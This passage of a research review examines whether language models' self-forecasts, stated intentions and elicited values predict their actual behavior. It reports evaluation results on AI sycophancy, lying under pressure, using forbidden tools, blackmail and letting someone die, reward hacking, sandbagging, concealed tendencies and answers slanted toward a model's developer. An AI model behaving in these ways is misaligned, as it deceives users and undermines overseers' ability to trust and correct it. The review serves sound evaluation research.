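| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.43 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
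| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| τ², handover | Passing the customer to a human | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.21 |
| τ², rules | Breaking the airline's rules | +0.11 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.29 |

Averaging many forecasts cancels some of their errors, which gives the last column an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge. Suppose each model's forecasts correlate at 0.25 with the behavior and at 0.5 with each other model's forecasts. The average of ten models' forecasts will then correlate with the behavior at 0.25 / √((1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10), or about 0.34. So the gap between +0.24 and +0.35 doesn't mean that one model typically predicts another better than that model predicts itself.

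The question about AI agents in general has a weakness too, because a model may answer it by imagining what it would do itself. Both questions would then draw on the same self-knowledge and should score alike. Rewording the instructions to avoid the word "you" made no difference, but a model could still imagine its own reply. There is some evidence that models do this. When they forecast the exam results of another, named model, their forecasts correlated at +0.28 with their own results and +0.21 with the named model's.

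Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's forecasts about itself with every model's behavior. If the forecasts drew on information specific to the forecaster, they should fit its own behavior clearly better than other models' behavior. The forecasts correlated with the forecaster's own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it compares one model's forecasts with one model's behavior at a time and doesn't depend on how a model interprets the question.

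### What remains after removing the shared part

A *partial correlation* measures whether a forecast adds anything to the cross-model mean. Let s be the forecast's correlation with the model's behavior, m its correlation with the cross-model mean, and r the cross-model mean's correlation with the behavior, as before. Then

partial correlation = (s − m × r) / √((1 − m²) × (1 − r²))

If s is 0.4, m is 0.5 and r is 0.8, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. All of the information that made the forecast look informative was about assistants in general.

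For forecasts from a description alone, the partial correlation was +0.04, which chance could easily produce. With the exact questions, it was +0.12 (confidence interval +0.05 to +0.20). Most of this came from sycophancy (+0.21) and DiscrimEval (+0.15).

This could be a trace of self-knowledge. It could also be shared knowledge that the cross-model mean misses, since a careful reader of the questions may notice difficulties that a small pool of models doesn't reveal. To separate the two, the researchers subtracted each model's forecast about AI agents from its forecast about itself, and checked whether the difference matched how the model's behavior departed from the cross-model mean. With the exact questions, the correlation was −0.03, or +0.05 with the rewritten instructions. Neither was distinguishable from zero, so the ways a model described itself as different from other assistants didn't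 predict how it actually differed.

More capable models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was 0.02 higher for the three frontier models than for the smaller models. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement is still possible.

### Ignorance or concealment

Perhaps the models know their tendencies and won't admit them. Survey researchers handle this problem with a *list experiment*. Some respondents see a list of harmless actions, others see the same list with a sensitive action added, and everyone reports only how many of the actions they would take. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the rate for the sensitive action without anyone having to admit to it.

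Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four evaluations, and the models' forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with their behavior. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time gave a correlation of about +0.47 for one model on PropensityBench, but didn't work for the others. Explaining exactly what the evaluation measured often made the models' denials stronger. On reward hacking, one Gemini model's average forecast fell from 75% to zero when the instructions described the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points.

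So some models hold back, at least on some topics. But the researchers found no way of asking that revealed self-knowledge in most models. The denials also can't explain why forecasts that varied sensibly from question to question still fit other models as well as the model that made them.

### A flattering shift

Asking a model about itself changed the level of its forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact questions. Their forecasts for themselves were higher on the capability evaluation, where a high rate is good, so they weren't just giving lower numbers whenever the question said "you".

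Blandfort and Pawar recommend the question about AI agents as the less biased of the two. Across all the evaluations, forecasts from a description were on average 19 points too low when the question was about the model and 7 points too low when it was about AI agents. The errors for the AI-agent question were more balanced but slightly larger, averaging 27 points compared with 25. On MASK, models that had seen the exact questions overestimated their lying by 15 points when asked about themselves and by 28 when asked about AI agents. An evaluator who can measure other models would do better to use their mean, which had an average error of 18 points and almost no bias, and required no questions to the model under test.

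### Training changes the behavior being forecast

If models lack self-knowledge, developers could try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to forecast how often they would answer yes to questions of a given kind. They then tested whether a model could forecast its *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often it endorses a behavior when endorsing means answering "yes" than when endorsing means answering "no". This gap barely correlates across models, so a model has plenty to learn about its own gap.

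On kinds of question that weren't in the training data, the correlation between a model's forecasts and its own current gaps ranged from −0.17 to +0.76 before training and from +0.72 to +0.95 after. But the training also changed the gaps, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 5 for Gemma 4 31B, so a model may learn to describe how it used to behave. After training, Qwen2.5 72B's forecasts correlated at 0.95 with its old behavior and 0.85 with its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say much the same of Llama, but in their figures its forecasts correlated more strongly with its new behavior (0.93) than with its old behavior (0.74). Evaluators can't know in advance which behavior the forecasts will fit better, so they have to measure the behavior again after training.

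Training can also make a model easier to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behavior on DiscrimEval rose by 0.41. The correlation for the cross-model mean also rose by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like other models, so only the remaining 0.29 could reflect self-knowledge. For the other three models, the remainder was 0.06 to 0.14, and there was no consistent gain on sycophancy or capability.

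Training on the single-prompt task that Binder and colleagues used didn't help Llama report how often it does something either. The training raised its accuracy in predicting its own next answer from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reports only went from +0.18 to +0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report an answer it is already computing, but that nothing it computes for one prompt represents how often it does something across many situations. They haven't tested this explanation.

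### Where the negative result is weak

The average over nine evaluations includes capability and reward hacking, which could hardly have revealed self-knowledge because their model-specific shares are so small.

The τ² evaluations have much larger model-specific shares, and on both, forecasts about the model itself beat forecasts about AI agents by about 0.2. Each evaluation has only seven conditions, so this could be chance, and other models' forecasts did about as well. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the overall average alone. The models saw only the opening of each τ² task, before the customer started to argue, so even a model that knew its own dispositions very well might fail to forecast how a long argument would end.

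DiscrimEval is a better test because its model-specific share is 0.76, its test part has 33 conditions, and the models see everything that defines a condition. Forecasts about the model and about AI agents both scored +0.26, and other models' forecasts scored +0.29. But the researchers had to drop five of the twelve models because of measurement noise, which leaves seven on the evaluation that matters most.

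Excluding cases without variation also removes some true self-reports. In nine cases, a model never showed the behavior in any test condition. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool on PropensityBench. If such a model says "I would never do that", it has described itself correctly, but the case drops out of the results because a correlation needs rates that vary. These correct denials still aren't informative, because models that did use the forbidden tools gave the same denial. A model might also have a zero rate because it recognized the test, which the study couldn't check.

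### Stated intentions that match behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found much higher correlations between what models report and what they do. They argue that earlier studies often failed because they used questions about broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. Their questionnaire instead follows the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it.

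Eleven models each completed four tasks. In the sycophancy task, the model first rates statements about a policy, such as whether it intends to follow that policy. The policy is either to use independent judgment or to defer when uncertain, and the other tasks have similar pairs. The model then answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree, and answers again. The researchers repeated this for both policies with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving 54 observations per model and task. From these they calculated a correlation within each model. A positive correlation means that the model acted more in line with a policy when it had endorsed that policy more strongly.

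| Task | Questionnaire in the same conversation | Questionnaire in a separate conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

On the first three tasks, a standard personality questionnaire reached +0.07 at best. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes in a given condition showed more stereotyping.

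The sycophancy result disappears in separate conversations because the questionnaire influences the answers that follow it. Without a questionnaire, models changed their answer to agree with the other person 55% of the time. They did so 43% of the time after rating statements about deferring, and almost never after rating statements about independent judgment. Even the personality questionnaire, which doesn't mention the task, reduced the rate to 17%. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore advise asking about a behavior in one conversation and measuring it in another.

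### Could the stated intentions be generic?

The honesty result mostly holds after separating the models' own dispositions from answers fixed by the task, so it is the best candidate for self-knowledge. But the study doesn't control for the possibility that one generic description fits every model. Suppose all eleven models rate calibrated confidence at 6 out of 7 and keeping one's confidence stable at 4, and all of them act more in line with the first policy. Every model's ratings would then correlate with its behavior, but they would predict any other model's behavior equally well.

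For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the observations form two clusters, one for each policy, and the correlation between intentions and behavior comes mainly from the difference between the clusters. The card game is the only case where stronger intentions go with matching behavior within a single policy.

The models differed widely. In the same conversation, the average correlation across tasks was +0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Results this different could occur even if every model described itself identically. If every model gives the same higher rating to one policy, the correlation will be positive for models whose behavior fits that policy better and negative for models whose behavior fits the other.

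Comparing models comes closer to a test, because it shows whether the models that report stronger intentions also act on them most. This is differential elevation, which the correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's study leave out. Kocielnik and colleagues report the relationship as a standardized slope, where 1 would mean that a model one standard deviation higher in intention is also one standard deviation higher in behavior. The slope was +0.24 for the card game, with an interval from +0.04 to +0.43. It was +0.16 for sycophancy and +0.13 for honesty, both with intervals that extend well below zero, and it was close to zero for implicit bias.

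The personality questionnaire produced several larger slopes. Models that described themselves as more neurotic took fewer risks (0.63). The slopes linking conscientiousness and openness to honesty about confidence were 0.68 and 0.54, but neither was statistically significant. An even larger slope, −0.96 for openness and implicit bias, was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. With eight combinations of trait and task and only eleven models, any of these slopes could be due to chance. Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless call self-reports useful for choosing between models, which is more than these results support.

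Questionnaires designed for language models have been suggested as a possible improvement on ones borrowed from human psychology, but suiting the questionnaire to models is apparently not enough. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tested such a questionnaire, with 300 items based on what language models do, such as how they respond in particular scenarios. The answers of 25 models were stable but did not predict the models' observed behavior.

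The results of Kocielnik and colleagues are compatible with those of Blandfort and Pawar. A model that endorses a policy and then follows it may be keeping to a commitment or acting on a norm that most assistants share. It can do either without knowing how it differs from other models. An evaluator could use the existing data to test whether the honesty ratings reflect such knowledge. All eleven models went through the same settings and policies, so the evaluator could compare each model's ratings with every other model's behavior, using separate conversations. If the correlation of +0.53 stays about the same in this comparison, the ratings describe assistants in general, but if it falls sharply, they contain something specific to the model that gave them.

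## Testing whether measured values belong to the model and guide its actions

Evaluators can infer what a model values by offering it pairs of outcomes and recording which it chooses, rather than relying on its description of itself. The inference holds only if the model makes the same choices when the options are reordered or reworded. If the claim is about the character of one model, its choices must also differ from those of other models. The claim can be relied on outside the test only if the model's actions match its choices.

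A model can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, it may choose consistently between charities but make the same choices as every other assistant, and those preferences may not affect how it helps a charity with a grant proposal. Different tests cover different conditions.

| Test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Repeat the choices with options reordered and reworded | Whether the choices are stable |
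| Fit one ranking and predict choices left out of the fit | Whether a single ranking describes the choices |
| Predict the model's choices from another model's ranking | Whether the ranking is specific to the model |
| Record actions in separate conversations | Whether actions match the ranking |
| Change only the outcome that an action leads to | Whether the outcome influences the action |

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

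A *utility* is a number for how strongly a model favors an outcome. One way to estimate utilities is a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the appeal of outcome i varies randomly around a mean μᵢ with variance σᵢ². The probability of choosing i over j is then

P(i over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A computer searches for the means and variances that make the recorded choices most probable.

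Suppose a model chooses a new library over a sports hall 84% of the time, and the sports hall over a parking lot 69% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1, so the library's utility is 1 above the sports hall's, and the sports hall's is 0.5 above the parking lot's. The model should therefore choose the library over the parking lot Φ(1.5) = 93% of the time. If it does, a single utility scale describes all three choices. If it instead prefers the parking lot to the library, its preferences form a cycle, which no such scale can fit.

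Only differences between utilities affect the choices, so the evaluator has to decide where zero lies. Setting the average to zero gives the library 0.83, the sports hall −0.17 and the parking lot −0.67. The sports hall's negative value means that it is below the average, not that the model objects to it. The post *do llms have stable preferences* uses a similar method, the Bradley–Terry model, but assigns a rating of zero to declining, so a negative rating means the model would rather decline.

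Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, over outcomes in four domains. In three domains, the outcomes were saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species. In the fourth, they were political policies. Zhou and Ackerman left 5% of the outcome pairs out of each fit and used the utilities to predict the model's choices on those pairs. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every model and domain.

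A single ranking therefore describes each model's choices well, but that ranking may not be specific to the model. Predictions were most accurate for religions (98.6%), a set in which the number of people saved ranged from 1 to 1,000. All seven models ranked saving 1,000 people at the top and saving one person at the bottom, so anyone who assumes that saving more people is better could predict many of these choices. All seven also ranked saving 60 humans first among the animal outcomes and saving one cockroach in the bottom three. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, describes the preferences as "generally pretty similar across models".

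The rankings differ in places. MiMo V2.5 Pro ranked requiring risk assessments for AI first, while no other model had that policy in its top three. To find out how much such differences matter, an evaluator could predict each model's held-out choices from its own utilities and from another model's. If Kimi's utilities predicted 90% of DeepSeek's choices and DeepSeek's own predicted 93%, only the three-point difference would be evidence of values specific to DeepSeek.

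### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferences affect the quality of a model's work. Each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

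To check that the judges could detect extra effort, the researchers also varied other parts of the prompt.

| Difference between the prompts | Entry whose wins they counted | Win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | High-utility | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | With the plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
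| Harmful outcome or no outcome | Harmful | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-utility entries' win rate runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect remains possible. But the judges tied on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, and counting each tie as half a win would lower the top of the interval to about 52%. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays produced a clear effect.

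The judges rated entries written after the plea for effort much higher than ordinary entries, so they could tell good work from bad, and the models had room to improve. Neither poor judging nor models already doing their best can therefore explain the null result, in which high-utility entries were no better than ordinary ones.

The results for harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate models. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the models wrote worse entries for them, even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. The models may have been partly refusing. Either way, unlike their individual rankings, an aversion the models seem to share did affect their work.

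The low-utility outcomes may also have been too pleasant for a fair test, because in three of the four domains they still involved saving someone or something. A model might prefer saving 60 giraffes to saving one and still write a good essay in either case. The policy domain is a better test because it includes outcomes that models may oppose, such as a national ban on abortion, but neither it nor the other domains showed the expected trend as the utility gap grew.

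Zhou and Ackerman suggest that troubling preferences found through pairwise choices are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for writing quality, but it doesn't follow for advice, where a model can act on a preference by recommending one option over another.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested both kinds of behavior. Five unnamed frontier models from two companies compared 72 entities in pairs and separately ranked 36 of them from most to least preferred. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92, so the preferences were stable across methods.

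In new conversations, the models advised a user which of two entities to donate to, and their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Asking for advice is very similar to asking the original preference question, though. A model that said it preferred one entity will probably recommend it too, especially since the prompt described the decision as subjective. The near-perfect correlations are therefore better evidence that the preferences are stable than that they guide other kinds of behavior. The refusals are more informative, because the preference questions didn't ask whether the model would decline.

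Slama and colleagues also had the models answer yes/no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test. Each prompt said that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship.

For one of the two models that favored preferred entities, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entity to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. A rank correlation measures how regularly accuracy rises with preference, and with thousands of questions per entity, even a tiny rise can produce a high correlation. Judging whether the effect matters therefore also requires the difference in accuracy.

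Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on harder tasks, where models used tools to research questions or solve security challenges. They tested only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small effect. They were interested in *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but they note that they did not measure it directly.

### Values that change an answer

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in answers that a model can shift without working any harder. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that a donation will go to a good cause if the estimate is above some threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models' estimates moved toward the side that helped the good cause.

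This needn't conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. A model can easily change 41 million spots to 36 million, and it is hard to tell which number is wrong, whereas writing a better essay takes skill. The giraffe test also compares good causes with bad ones rather than greater goods with lesser ones. However, in a small exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient, so effort may respond to preferences in some settings.

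Another of their tests measured preferences separately from the behavior. Models rated 100 leisure activities, then in new conversations picked one of two activities for a group of friends who had asked for a random choice. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could read a clock to the microsecond, because it often decided how to interpret the time only after seeing it. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a coin-flipping tool.

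Here the model's actions clearly follow its stated preferences, against the user's instructions. But the ratings may reflect what the model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it favors. Betley and colleagues also collected ratings of the users' welfare, but these were too similar to the preferences to rule this out. It's also unclear whether the preferences are specific to GPT-5.5. If most assistants dislike hunting trips and like hikes, another model's ratings might predict its picks almost as well.

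Their tests of company loyalty are better evidence about individual models. In one, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The user's choice of company doesn't change the odds for the whole market, so the facts can't explain the shift. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. If something in the wording favored Anthropic, the GPT models should have shifted too.

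The bias also appeared in career advice. When a user asked for research on whether an interesting job matters, Claude Fable 5 mentioned a paper on making dull jobs more meaningful in 50% of replies if the duller job was at Anthropic, but in 15% if the user would be leaving Anthropic for the duller job.

These comparisons show that Claude's answers depend on its developer in a way that the other models' don't. They don't test whether a separately measured value predicts the answers, because Betley and colleagues inferred the loyalty from the answers themselves. Betley and colleagues also warn that a model with no bias may simply not care which company benefits. Such a model could still let other values influence its answers.

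### Separating values from beliefs

An evaluator can infer a model's values from its decision only if the evaluator knows the model's beliefs. Suppose a model must diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, or defer to someone else, and it assigns a 20% probability to illness. If the penalty is 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, the expected penalties are 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "healthy", 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for "ill" and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. If it assigned a 60% probability to illness, the expected penalty for "ill" would fall to 0.4, and a model with the same values should answer "ill" instead.

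Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models for both probabilities and decisions in medical cases. They then looked for the costs that best explained the decisions, using

P(action) = e^(−expected cost of the action / β) / sum of the same term over all actions

where β is the amount of randomness. Doubling every cost and β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the method can estimate only ratios, such as how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm.

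The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs that the models described in general terms matched only 24% to 58%. The comparison favors the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, so a rule of always deferring would describe their decisions well without any estimate of their values.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers fitted preferences only to answers outside the games, then predicted choices in each game's final round, when players no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive.

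### Ratings, forced choices and free answers

Even without consequences, a model's values can appear to change with the format of the question. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 35 model configurations the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The answer GLM-4.7 wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

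Chetvergov and colleagues had enough usable data to compare ratings with choices in 17 configurations. The typical configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with tied ratings counted as half a match. Ten configurations passed all the checks for a consistent relationship between ratings and choices. The order of the responses also affected choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test this, so using only one order could have given the wrong winner.

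Chetvergov and colleagues also converted the answers in each format into a profile of Schwartz's ten values. The typical correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The last two may be low partly because values are hard to score in free text. The main scoring method found a value in only 53.1% of the free answers, while the alternatives found one in 96% or more. The researchers therefore don't treat any of the three correlations as established.

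When a model later had to choose between its own free answer and the prepared responses, it strongly preferred its own, with a typical preference of 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. This might be a stable personal preference, or an answer written for the situation might be better than a prepared one, in which case other models would choose it too. Having a second model make the same choices would help distinguish these explanations.

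Reasoning doesn't necessarily bring a model's answers closer to its stated values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the average distance between the two rose slightly, from 0.1685 to 0.1785, when models reasoned step by step.

Some of the change between formats is common to all models. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* compared ten models' questionnaire profiles with the values they expressed when two values conflicted. In the conflicts, tradition and benevolence (care for people close to oneself) gained importance in all ten models, while power and conformity lost importance in nine. On average, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the majority direction on each value, compared with about 6.2 if each model had shifted at random. A gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its decisions may therefore not be peculiar to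 that model.

Models' decisions can be more alike than their questionnaire answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* had ten models from the United States and China choose between actions that expressed different values in 3,000 situations from Reddit. The profiles of chosen values correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. A model's questionnaire profile correlated with its own chosen values at only 0.32 on average. So another model's decisions would predict a model's overall priorities far better than its own questionnaire does.

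The paper contrasts this uniformity with the profiles of 47 people, which correlated with one another at anywhere from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of that contrast arises because the people answered far fewer questions. Each person made about 107 choices, so a value that someone picks 10% of the time has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Most models answered 15,000 questions, which reduces the error to about 0.2 points. The models could also make different decisions in many situations and still have nearly identical totals for the ten values.

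### Questionnaires written for people

People's answers to questionnaires have some connection with their everyday responses. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of eight open models. They compared each model's questionnaire answers with the probabilities it gave to prepared replies to real users' questions. Earlier research had linked each reply to values and personality traits by asking people how closely it matched their own thinking.

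Two versions of a values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their rankings correlated at only 0.31 and 0.28 with the ranking based on reply probabilities. The questionnaire items often make it obvious which value they measure, so a model can recognize the value and answer as a good assistant should. When the researchers rewrote items to make the value less obvious, models answered items about the same value less consistently.

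Reply probabilities are also an imperfect measure of behavior, since a model might never write any of the five prepared replies. But when Song and colleagues sampled ten replies from a model and ranked them with the five prepared ones by probability, the most probable prepared reply typically came fourth out of 15, so the prepared replies were at least plausible for these models.

Questionnaire scores can also reflect a real difference between models, but not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mindfulness and personality. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. It partly reflected how readily models claimed to have feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how far they gave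 socially desirable answers.

A model with a low empathy score might therefore only be unwilling to say that it feels anything. When asked to answer as a typical human, models disagreed less on many of the items most closely tied to this dimension. This interpretation is only partial, because the six item properties that human raters scored explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension.

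Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain what an evaluator would need to show before comparing models' scores with people's. They describe the answer to an item as

answer = α + λ × trait + error

where α is the usual answer at a trait level of zero and λ is how strongly the trait affects the answer. A test has *measurement invariance* if people and models with the same trait level give each answer with the same probability. If α is one point higher for models, a model and a person with the same trait will get different scores. If λ is zero for models, their scores reveal nothing about the trait. The same requirement applies when an evaluator compares two kinds of model.

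An evaluator who only wants to predict a model's behavior can skip the comparison with people and test the prediction directly, as Contreras did with a questionnaire written for models.

### Predicting one model's actions from another's values

Most of these studies compare a model's values with its own actions. A strong correlation could still come entirely from values that every assistant shares. To test whether model A's own values add anything, an evaluator can take these steps:

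1. Measure the values of A and several other models with the same questions, including at least one close relative of A.
2. Record A's actions in separate conversations.
3. Predict A's actions from the other models' values, one model at a time and then using their average.
4. Add A's own values to the prediction, and measure the improvement on situations that played no part in fitting it.
5. Repeat the test with each of the other models in A's place.

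Only the improvement in step 4 counts as evidence for values specific to A. For example, suppose A's values correlate with its actions at p = 0.80, B's values correlate with A's actions at q = 0.76, and the two models' values correlate with each other at s = 0.90. B's values alone explain 0.76² = 58% of the variation in A's actions. Together, the two sets of values explain

(p² + q² − 2pqs) / (1 − s²) = 65%

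A's own values therefore add 7 percentage points. Without the control, the evaluator might have credited them with 0.80² = 64%.

Measurement error can distort the result in either direction, so the evaluator should ask the value questions several times. The evaluator should also report results separately for situations where A's values and the other models' values predict different actions.

The control tests whether the values are specific to A, so A's values may still affect its actions even if the improvement is zero. For example, A and B may both care about animals, and this may guide what both of them do. To find out whether A's values influence its actions, the evaluator still has to change what is at stake, as Zhou and Ackerman did with their sponsored outcomes.

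Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier research on stated values and behavior lacks "a baseline that predicts behavior without consulting the model under test". They ran such a baseline for models' forecasts of their own behavior, though not for their values, and found the forecasts almost entirely generic. Betley and colleagues' company tests come close to providing this control for one value, since they compare models from different developers on the same prompts.

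Slama and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman, and Chetvergov and colleagues relate each model's behavior only to its own ratings or preferences. Their data may already allow comparisons with other models' ratings or preferences. Slama and colleagues' five models all ranked the same 72 entities and gave advice about them, so anyone with the data could correlate each model's advice with all five rankings. If the correlations with other models' rankings were also around 0.95, the advice would reflect preferences that the five models share.

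### When to keep the shared part

Removing the behavior that models share is the right way to study one model's character, but it can hide a danger common to all of them. If ten assistants each revealed a patient's confidential record in 8% of cases when a caller sounded upset, a test of model-specific behavior would find no difference between them. A hospital that handles 1,000 such calls a month would still have about 80 disclosures, whichever assistant it bought.

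| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Is this assistant safe enough to use? | Its absolute rate of harmful actions |
| Which assistant should the hospital buy? | Absolute rates, and the differences between them |
| Does this model have an unusual character? | Its differences from other models |
| Did the latest training cause the problem? | Its difference from the previous version |

A tendency that assistants share can be harder to deal with than one found in only one of them, because the hospital can't avoid it by switching assistants, and a second assistant that checks the first may make the same mistake.

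Zhou and Ackerman's *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a possible example in its rankings, where the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. Subtracting the models' average ranking would remove most of this preference. But if the preference affected decisions about medical care or loans, people would suffer the same discrimination whether one model had it or all of them did. The writing tasks showed no sign that the preference affects the quality of a model's work, but they didn't require models to decide who receives something.

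To estimate how often the assistant would make this mistake at the hospital, the evaluator needs a representative sample of real calls, not scenarios selected because models disagree on them. The hospital should then compare that rate with the rate it can tolerate, or with how often its human staff make the same mistake. The average rate for other assistants is the wrong standard because all of them may be unsafe.
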